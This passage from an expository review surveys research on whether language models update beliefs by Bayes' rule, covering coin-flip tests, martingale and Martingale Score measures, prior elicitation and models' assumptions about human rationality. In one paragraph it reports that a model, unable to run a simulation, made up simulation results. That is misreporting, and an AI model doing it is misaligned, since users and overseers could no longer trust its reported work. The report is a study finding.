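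$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training data, and the last term is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. With more training, the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts toward the memorizing predictor. More tasks raise the penalty and delay this shift, perhaps indefinitely. The formula's only fitted parameters are α, β and γ. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average.

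Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, networks only move closer to ridge regression. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks. Wider networks also memorized more. They argue that the networks are still Bayesian if the prior includes a preference for simple solutions. Their account has only three numbers fitted across 11 training runs, which leaves little room to make it fit any behaviour. The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, so it has not yet predicted how the networks treat sequences from new tasks.

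### What does not carry over to language models

These experimenters all knew the prior, but nobody knows the mixture of tasks in a language model's training data. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear even how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Without this information, one can't say whether a model's prior over travellers resembles a few stock types or a continuous range.

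The hidden variable also changes. In the regression experiments, the model is trained and tested on predicting outcomes for the same kind of task. A language model is pretrained to predict how a document continues, but an assistant has to infer what a user wants. A web page that describes two slow, expensive flights may be a complaint or a guide to collecting miles. The model's likelihoods therefore reflect how people write about choices, which may differ from how they make them.

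Finally, a language model's users are not drawn from its training mixture, so even exact Bayesian inference under that mixture could pull estimates of their intent too far toward the prior. No one can compute the exact Bayesian answer for such a model, so researchers have to check whether its answers are consistent with each other in the ways Bayes' rule requires whatever the prior, or try to infer the prior from the answers.

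## Tests of whether language models update by Bayes' rule

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips to measure pretrained models' initial predictions and how much flips in the prompt change them. Coins suit this test because they have one unknown, the chance of landing heads. A tester who chooses a prior for that chance can compute the right prediction after any run of flips.

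### Coin flips

The usual prior for a coin is a Beta distribution, whose density at a chance of heads θ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The likelihood of $k$ heads in $n$ flips is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta$(\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k)$, with mean

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}=B\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}+(1-B)\,\frac{k}{n},\qquad B=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

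A Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior works like $\alpha+\beta$ earlier flips, of which $\alpha$ were heads. A Beta(6,4) prior expects 60% heads and counts as much as ten flips. After 5 heads in 20 flips, it becomes Beta(11,19) and predicts 11/30, or about 37% heads, compared with 25% in the data. A Beta(60,40) prior also expects 60% heads, but the same flips lower the prediction only to 54%. A model's first prediction therefore reveals only the mean of its prior, and the prior's strength has to be inferred from how fast later predictions move.

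Gupta and colleagues measured models' initial predictions by comparing the probabilities of heads and tails as the next word after 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the small open models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever percentage of heads the prompt stated. Post-trained models, which are also trained to follow instructions, did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never land heads.

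Examples worked better than descriptions. Three flips in the prompt brought Llama-3.1-8B much closer to the true bias, although a gap remained even after 100. Bayes' rule also leaves some gap. With a Beta(6,4) prior and 20 heads in 100 flips, the correct prediction is 0.24 rather than 0.20. In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, model size barely changed the starting bias, and the largest model mostly made worse use of the flips.

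To look at the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues switched coins halfway, with 50 flips at 75% heads and then 50 at 25%. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not reproduce the models' predictions. A version that forgets did much better. It multiplies both counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+1\ \text{(heads)}\ \text{or}\ \gamma\alpha\ \text{(tails)},$$

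and likewise for β. The best-fitting γ ran from 0.31 to 0.91. In the long run the two counts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about eight flips for Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) and two for its post-trained version (γ = 0.47). Even the longest memory, that of the post-trained Mistral-7B, was about eleven flips.

Forgetting makes the order of the evidence matter. With the same Beta(6,4) prior, 5 heads in 20 flips, and a discount of 0.88 per flip, the predicted probability of heads is 0.52 if the five heads came last and 0.12 if they came first. Without the discount, it is 0.37 in either order.

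Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors rather than bad updating. The models' discounting of old flips would fit that conclusion poorly if the coin never changed, but this coin did change, and a reasoner who expects changes should discount old flips. Similarly, forgetting a user's old bookings is sensible if their tastes shift, but it limits how much a model can learn about a user whose tastes are stable.

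In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) repeated the coin test on seven post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 flips and a uniform prior as the reference. Smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often went too far toward 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues call the Bayesian match in the earlier study "highly circumstantial". A strong prior could explain the smaller models' predictions. No Beta prior can explain the overshooting, because the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the frequency in the data. Overshooting would require either a prior concentrated around a few values, such as an expectation that most coins land nearly always on one side, or a fault in the updating. The smaller models' predictions also changed visibly when the same flips arrived one per message instead of all in one prompt.

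In another test, Samanta and colleagues gave models a prompt that described four types of film viewer by their average ratings, then listed 50 ratings by a new viewer, with the film titles disguised. The models had to infer the viewer's type and predict a further rating. Errors were measured by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error about the viewer's type fell from 61 to 45, but the error in the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable because the models had only the average ratings for each type, while the reference had the full distribution. But that doesn't explain why the predictions got worse as the inferences about type got better. The models seem to have formed a reasonable belief about the viewer's type and then failed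 to use it to predict the rating.

### Order and the martingale property

The coin tests compare a model with a prior that the tester chose, so a mismatch may mean only that the model has a different prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem by testing for properties that every Bayesian reasoner must have, whatever its prior.

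The first is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if all orderings of its observations are equally probable, as with flips of one coin or patients who enter a trial in random order. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that someone treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable if and only if they predict like a Bayesian who has some prior and regards the observations as independent given an unknown quantity.

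Exchangeability implies the martingale property: today's prediction equals the average of tomorrow's predictions, weighted by how probable today's prediction makes each outcome. After 5 heads in 20 flips, the reasoner with the Beta(6,4) prior predicts heads with probability 11/30. Another head would raise this to 12/31, and a tail would lower it to 11/31. The average is

$$\frac{11}{30}\cdot\frac{12}{31}+\frac{19}{30}\cdot\frac{11}{31}=\frac{341}{930}=\frac{11}{30}.$$

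A predictor without this property can shift its average forecast by generating data itself. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. Generated results add no new evidence, so the forecast for patient 51 should be the same on average whether or not the model first generates results for the other missing patients. If it shifts, the model has created information out of nothing, which they call an "introspective hallucination".

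The tests by Falck and colleagues work the same way. They gave a model real observations, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the average drifted along the continuations and whether successive values were related as a Bayesian's would be. The models included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, violations became frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a made-up medical task, written in words, where each patient had or lacked a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

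The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors add up. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps will make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations, where the failures on numbers and on the medical task are harder to explain by accumulated errors.

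Passing the martingale test would not have proved much either. A model that ignored every flip and always predicted 60% heads would have the martingale property, because it behaves like a Bayesian with an infinitely strong prior. An assistant that recommended the cheap flight to everyone, regardless of their past bookings, could pass in the same way. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks as it should with more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

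Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, replied that the test requires a property transformers are not built to have. A language model receives each word's position along with the word, since order usually matters in text. When training data present the same items in random orders, training minimises the average loss over those orders. Chlon and colleagues therefore argue that the model should be judged on whether it is close to Bayesian on average over orderings, and they prove that it can be, for a simplified model of coin flips.

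Their best-known measurement is how much the log probability of the last item changes when the model sees one more item before it. In balanced sequences of zeros and ones, this gap averaged 0.74 with 10 items and 0.26 with 50. A Bayesian's predictions would also change, because each new item is evidence, but with a uniform prior the gaps would be only about 0.11 and 0.02. Compared with that Bayesian, the model did worse on the longer sequences.

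A cleaner experiment shuffled the items without changing the number of ones. The standard deviation of the model's prediction was about 10 percentage points with 20 items and 5 with 200. Chlon and colleagues attribute this variation to position information. When they trained small transformers without it, the predictions did not depend on order. But the predictions of small transformers with position information also varied very little, with standard deviations of 0.1 percentage points or less. Position information makes order effects possible, but their size in a commercial model probably depends more on its training text, where order carries meaning.

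Averaging the predictions over $k$ random orderings divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so 16 orderings would reduce a standard deviation of 10 points to 2.5. This is practical when the order of the examples is arbitrary. It can't correct a bad prior, which biases the predictions in the same direction for every ordering, and it would discard information if a user's latest remark was meant to correct an earlier one. An ordinary user also gets an answer based on only one ordering, so a model that is Bayesian on average can still give a poor answer when the examples happen to come in an unlucky order.

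Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. On average, its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Repeating an answer adds no outside evidence, so the experiment tests the stability of a belief rather than learning.

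How a language model departs from Bayes' rule may matter more than whether it follows the rule exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models are useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because its departures from them are informative. For steering a model, it is most useful to know whether it updates too little or too much on new evidence.

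### Beliefs that predict their own changes

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measure of direction. If beliefs change only in response to evidence, nobody should be able to predict the change from the starting belief alone. They fitted a straight line to many questions at once:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=M\,b_{\text{before}}+c+\text{error}.$$

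The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. A score of zero means the starting belief doesn't predict the change. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If one belief starts at 0.7 and another at 0.3, a score of 0.1 means the change in the first will be 0.04 higher on average than the change in the second.

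One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The models reasoned in writing, and GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step from 0 to 1. The study's score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. Its average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically barely lowered it. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions.

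Some caution is warranted. All three exceptions occurred when the model was told to stick to its initial view, an instruction that should have raised the score. Also, the judge rates expressed confidence, and people often open with hedges and end with a firm conclusion. A model that copies this habit would get a positive score even if only its wording changed. He and colleagues studied only models' own reasoning and left new outside evidence to later work.

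*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) supplied such evidence and found the opposite pattern. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments, such as which ingredients to combine in a reaction, and received the real results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model read each model's reasoning in every round and estimated the probability that the model assigned to each option being part of the best combination. These estimates largely agreed with estimates based on the models' choices, with a correlation of 0.76.

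Akke and colleagues first had to repair the score. Suppose the judge by chance rates a belief 0.1 too high. The starting belief then looks 0.1 too high and the next change 0.1 too low. Over many ratings, high starting beliefs go with falls, even for a perfectly rational agent. If the judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, such an agent's score tends toward

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

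instead of zero, where $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is the variance of its true beliefs. The repair brings in the belief from one round earlier, because the judge's error in that round affects neither the current belief nor the next change:

$$\tilde M=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\;b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\;b_{t-1})}.$$

For a simulated rational agent, the original score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that the judge's errors in different rounds are unrelated. Because the bias lowers scores, it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. If anything, it would have hidden some of the entrenchment.

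Even after the correction, the five models had negative scores. A second measure gave a consistent result. It compares how much beliefs move, as the sum of squared changes, with how much uncertainty falls. For a rational agent, the two are equal on average. A belief that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has moved without reducing uncertainty. This may happen once by chance, but these models' beliefs moved too much on average. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones, and Akke and colleagues infer that the first results overwrite most of the prior.

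A correct reasoner also learns most at the start, so a large first move doesn't prove overreaction. In the flight example, the first choice shifts the correct estimate by 0.28, and the next three shift it by an average of 0.14 each. The excess movement is better evidence, but it is also ambiguous. Changes in rational beliefs are unpredictable only if outcomes match the prior on average. If a model started out overconfident about which ingredients work, correct updating would make it less confident as the results came in, and this would look like overreaction. However, the models overreacted just as much when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated words for cars, animals and trees, which left them little prior knowledge to be overconfident about. This makes overconfidence less likely to be the full explanation.

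The two studies can both be right. The models in He and colleagues' study mostly deliberated without new facts, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new data every round. A model could grow more confident in its first guess about a user while it thinks, and still revise that guess too much after the user's next choice. But the studies also used different models and subjects, and neither measured beliefs about users.

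### When the prompt supplies the prior

All these difficulties come from not knowing the model's prior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) removes them by stating the prior in the prompt. Its environment, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins and properties, so no model can have read about them. Each world has eight types of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each type, how its properties vary, and how each experiment depends on those properties. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and gives a probability for each type. In the simple version a formula gives the exact posterior, while the hard version requires simulation.

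They also used the game of 20 Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. There is no external standard for how probable a "yes" is for each animal, so the reference used the model's own probabilities. It started with equal probabilities for the animals on the model's current list, then multiplied each by the model's likelihood for every answer. This tests only whether the model is consistent with itself, so a model with false beliefs about which animals swim could still get a perfect score.

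In both environments, Filbry and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, from the correct probabilities $p$ to the model's $q$. This direction heavily penalises a model for ruling out something that is still possible. To keep the result finite, they raised any probability below one in a million to that level.

Five open models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and two versions of Gemma 4) first answered without written reasoning. All diverged substantially from Bayesian updating after a few experiments. By the end, the average probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

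A smaller problem with four proteins and equal prior odds gives an example of the error. One measurement leaves two serious candidates, with correct probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%. The larger Gemma 4, answering directly, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It picked the right protein and correctly ruled out the other two, but it treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29 as if the ratio were 1.8. This would look just like over-shrinkage if the prior were unknown, but the prompt stated the prior, so the error must lie in how the model used the evidence.

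With reasoning switched on, the same model wrote out each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and got exactly 96.7%. The three newer open models have a reasoning mode, which brought their divergence in the simple version of ProteinWorld close to zero. The larger Gemma 4 matched the Bayesian agent throughout, and in 20 Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes and answers that were cut off. The models also wrote thousands of words rechecking results that were already right.

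Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve the hard version by reasoning alone. It correctly recognised that the problem called for random simulation, but it had no means of running one, so it described a simulation and made up the results. When the instructions forbade simulation, it reasoned from rough averages and ruled out two proteins that were still quite possible. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation. The table gives its answers for one small example with equal prior odds and two experiments, with the divergence computed from the rounded probabilities.

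| Condition | Somatoplexin | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 84.7% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 1.1 |
| Reasoning, simulation forbidden | 0% | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% | 4.9 |
| Reasoning and code | 26.6% | 37.2% | 21.4% | 14.8% | about 0 |
| Reference | 26.1% | 36.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 0 |

So the failures of direct answers don't show that a model can't update correctly. Most of the coin tests took a probability directly from the model's prediction of the next word, without letting it calculate first, and they used models much weaker than today's. An assistant that reasons before it answers may do far better with the same evidence.

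Filbry and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that a model has a single prior. They asked models for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For instance, someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50% would pay 1.10 for bets that return at most 1. When each question came in a separate conversation, nearly every model tested was open to such bets in more than half of the cases. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A model's expectations about users may likewise vary between conversations.

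Above all, ProteinWorld can't show whether those expectations are right, because the prompt contains everything the model would otherwise have to guess. For the traveller with two odd bookings, the equivalent prompt would state how common loyalty to an airline is and how often loyal and other travellers choose the worse-looking flight. A reasoning model should then easily reach the correct 84%. Real users don't supply these figures, and if the model's own prior makes loyalty ten times rarer, it will reach 33% even with flawless arithmetic.

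## Recovering a model's prior from its answers

If a language model has a prior about how common loyal travellers are, it shows up only as a tendency in the model's answers, so a tester has to infer the prior from them. Researchers have adapted methods that psychologists use for the same problem with people.

### A chain of guesses

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a procedure in which each answer is used to generate the next question. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how old he would live to be. If the model answered 80, a program picked a random age between 1 and 80 and asked about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the answers follow a stable distribution that doesn't depend on the first age. For certain kinds of reasoner, that distribution is the prior.

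To see why, call the guess $h$ and the data $d$. The program draws data from $p(d\mid h)$, and the reasoner draws a new guess $h'$ from its posterior, $p(h'\mid d)$. If the current guesses already follow the prior, the next ones follow

$$\sum_{d}p(h'\mid d)\sum_{h}p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_{d}p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h').$$

The prior therefore reproduces itself. Statisticians know the procedure as Gibbs sampling, and under mild conditions it reaches this distribution from any starting point.

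In the flight example, one traveller in ten is loyal to an airline. Loyal travellers pick the worse-looking flight 70% of the time, and others pick it 10% of the time. The reasoner guesses a type, the program generates one booking by a traveller of that type, and the reasoner guesses again from the booking alone. Its posterior probability of loyalty is 44% after the worse-looking flight and 3.6% after the cheap one. In a chain that starts at "loyal", the probability of guessing "loyal" again is 32% in the first round, 15% in the second and 11% in the third, and it settles at 10%.

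Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. They chose quantities for which psychologists had already run such chains with people: how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, how often a coin lands heads, and six everyday quantities (men's lifespans, film revenues, film lengths, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times). GPT-4's distributions resembled the human ones, with peaks in about the same places for the everyday quantities. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because the human data survived only as published graphs. The clearest difference was in pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate, seemingly because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

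The proof assumes that the program generates data with the same probabilities the model uses to interpret them. Suppose a model has the correct 10% prior but assigns a 35% chance to an ordinary traveller picking the worse-looking flight, while the program has ordinary travellers pick it only 10% of the time. The chain then settles at 6.7%. The tester would conclude that the model's prior is wrong, when the model actually overestimates how noisy ordinary travellers' choices are.

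This matters most where nobody knows the right likelihood. Zhu and Griffiths also elicited dates for future events from GPT-4, with medians of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. Each prompt gave the year of an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, which the program drew uniformly from the years between 2024 and the previous answer. They chose that rule to assume as little as possible, but GPT-4's prior may well place the two milestones closer together, in which case the medians partly reflect the rule.

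### Answers that are not samples

The reasoner must also draw its guesses at random from the posterior. Even when a traveller chooses the worse-looking flight, the probability that they are loyal is only 44%. A reasoner that always guessed the more likely type would therefore guess that every traveller is disloyal, and its chain would imply that there are no loyal travellers.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, used this point to challenge one of the earlier results. GPT-4 had seen the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its chains piled up near 0% and 100% heads, as if it expected most coins to be completely one-sided. Cui and Yu considered a model with no prior at all, which just repeats the observed proportion. If $\omega_i$ is the number of heads in round $i$, then

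$$\omega_i\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(10,\ \frac{\omega_{i-1}}{10}\right).$$

Such a chain eventually reaches ten heads or ten tails by chance, and then stays there. The average number of heads doesn't change from one step to the next, so a chain that starts with seven heads in ten has a 70% probability of ending at all heads. The procedure produces this result, which could be mistaken for a strange prior.

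The remedy is to vary the starting point, because it affects where the copying model ends up but not the distribution a Bayesian sampler settles into. Cui and Yu tried this on six models. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the copying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each reached the same distribution from every start, but none of the three distributions had the two extreme peaks. Both Claude models' distributions centred on 50% heads, and Llama's leaned towards fewer heads. GPT-4o ended at all heads nearly every time, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could only get stuck at all heads. On lifespans, the starting point didn't affect the final distribution for any of the six models. Cui and Yu didn't retest the original GPT-4, so its coin prior could still be real, but the lifespan results look much more reliable.

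Even a chain that forgets its starting point can give the wrong spread for the prior. For example, suppose a model has a Beta(6,4) prior, which counts as much as ten flips, and reports its posterior mean instead of a random draw. Its chain forgets the start and centres correctly on 60% heads, but its standard deviation is 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the prior. A tester would conclude that the prior is worth 30 flips, and would therefore predict far too much shrinkage in the model's estimates of users. Iterated learning is therefore better at finding the centre of a model's prior than its spread, unless the tester can show that the answers are random draws.

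### Prompts that carry no evidence

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid chains. They read the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers and ask what single prior would best explain them across many prompts. For prompt $i$, let $y_i$ be the list of log-ratios, meaning the log probability of each answer minus that of a reference answer. The model is

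$$y_i=u+\delta_i+\eta_i,$$

where $u$ is a prior term shared by all prompts, $\delta_i$ is the evidence in prompt $i$, and $\eta_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This is Bayes' rule in log odds, as in the flight example, with noise added.

Inferring $u$ is itself a Bayesian problem, so the tester needs a prior for it. Cheng and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\tau$. They find the most probable $u$ by numerical optimisation, but with $m$ prompts it also has a simple formula:

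$$\hat u=\frac{m}{m+\tau\sigma^2}\,(\bar y-\bar\delta).$$

The estimate is the average log-ratio, minus the average evidence, shrunk slightly toward equal odds. With hundreds of prompts the shrinkage is usually negligible.

The hard part is knowing $\delta_i$. In a synthetic test, Cheng and colleagues invented a prior over 26 answers, added evidence that favoured two of them, and told the algorithm exactly how strong that evidence was. The algorithm recovered the prior, while a plain average of the outputs did not. For real models, they chose prompts in which the evidence should be zero. The first set used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave small models 200 strings of random letters, said each was encrypted text, and asked for the shift. Since the strings contained no message, every shift from 0 to 25 was equally likely.

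All three models still gave clearly more probability to some shifts than to others. Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a few small shifts, and the 4B model had a single dominant peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

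Cheng and colleagues then used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They kept only the questions whose text doesn't settle the answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and his grandson and ask which is bad with phones. One answer fits the stereotype, another goes against it, and the third, which is correct, is that nobody can tell. They estimated a separate prior over these three kinds of answer for each of six subjects: age, disability, gender identity, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

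BBQ's usual bias score for such questions equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones. A model that splits its answers 55%, 35% and 10% (stereotyped, anti-stereotyped, unknown) scores 0.20, and so does one that splits them 25%, 5% and 70%. The recovered priors distinguish such cases. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion. On disability, it seldom chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both other answers. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown", and the rest of its probability leaned toward the stereotype. On age, Gemma 3 4B and Llama both had high scores and put little probability on "unknown", but Gemma 3 4B favoured the stereotype over its opposite much more strongly. Gemma 3 1B often split its probability about evenly between the stereotype and its opposite, which kept its score close to zero even though it was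 guessing instead of answering "unknown".

Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior is a surrogate that summarizes the model's tendencies. They don't claim that the model stores a prior or reasons by Bayes' rule. They also conclude from narrow 95% intervals that the priors are well identified. But the intervals measure how precisely the data fix the average $u$, and they narrow as the number of prompts grows. They would be narrow even if the model's leanings varied widely from one prompt to the next.

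Real user requests do contain evidence, and the method can't yet separate a model's prior from how the model interprets that evidence. In the example of the traveller's two bookings, an estimate of loyalty that looks too low may come from the prior or from the interpretation. Cheng and colleagues leave such prompts to later work and suggest that the evidence term might be learnable from the prompts themselves.

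### Using recovered priors to predict answers

A recovered prior is useful if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. Zhu and Griffiths tested this for genes and proteins. They asked GPT-4 for new judgments about samples of different sizes, then computed what a Bayesian would answer under three priors: the recovered one, a uniform one, and one that psychologists had proposed for people, which favours a few strong causes.

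For proteins that switch a gene on, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's judgments slightly better than the alternatives. Its typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.21 for the uniform prior and 0.25 for the psychologists' prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgments than the uniform prior's did (0.79 against 0.72), but its typical error was slightly larger (0.27 against 0.26). So most of the predictive power came from the data and Bayes' rule. Zhu and Griffiths did not run this test for coins or everyday quantities. Cheng and colleagues compared their priors with scores from the same benchmark, so their results show that the priors describe the answers well but not that they predict new ones.

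Asking a model directly for its prior is simpler, and experimenters have done so for travellers' tastes in flights and for the choices of new users. But the stated prior may differ from the one the model uses when it sees examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes checking this by fitting a simple formula, such as a linear one, to the model's in-context predictions and comparing the distribution of the fitted parameters with the stated prior.

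A model's actions can also differ from what its answers suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' own preferences from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict their choices in the last round of economic games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. This study tested models' own preferences, but an assistant's stated beliefs about a user could similarly fail to predict its recommendations.

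### How much a choice reveals

To get from a choice to an intent, a model needs a likelihood as well as a prior: how reliably do people choose what they want? The standard formula in psychology gives option $j$, with value $U_j$ to the chooser, the probability

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\beta U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta U_k}}.$$

The number β measures how rational people are, from choosing at random when it is zero to nearly always taking the best option when it is large. Suppose the worse-looking flight is worth one unit more than the cheap one to a loyal traveller and one unit less to anybody else. Choosing it then has a likelihood ratio of $e^{\beta}$ in favour of loyalty. If one traveller in ten is loyal, a single such choice raises the probability of loyalty from 10% to 23% when β is 1 and to 69% when β is 3. A model that overestimates people's rationality will therefore treat a mistaken choice as stronger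 evidence than it is, and shrink its estimate too little towards the prior.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. Models predicted what a participant would choose in each problem, either immediately or after written reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with the real choices and with the simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff).

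| Correlation of predictions | With expected value, immediate | With expected value, reasoned | With real choices, immediate | With real choices, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

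People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. With reasoning, every model predicted more rational behaviour than that, and the stronger models mostly overestimated people's rationality by more. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those the human participants had made.

Part of the gap could come from the question. In a check on 1,000 problems, models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, and a forecaster who must name one option should name the likelier one, even if 40% of people choose the other. But Liu and colleagues also asked what share of people would choose each gamble, and the correlations with expected value fell only slightly. (Such repeated answers are also just what spoils iterated learning.)

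Liu and colleagues' other experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to wants. Models saw pairs of choices between bundles of sweets and judged which choice was better evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking it over two other sweets together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The researchers used each model's judgments on all 1,081 pairs to rank the 47 choices. GPT-4o's ranking, with reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier study and at 0.95 with a rational model's. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87.

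People also interpret others' choices as if the choosers were rational, so a model can closely match how people interpret choices while being wrong about how people make them. An assistant that learns from bookings needs to be right about how people make choices. The experiment can't show how large the resulting error would be, because a ranking shows which choice is stronger evidence but not how strong it is. Models using a β of 1 and a β of 3 could produce very similar rankings.

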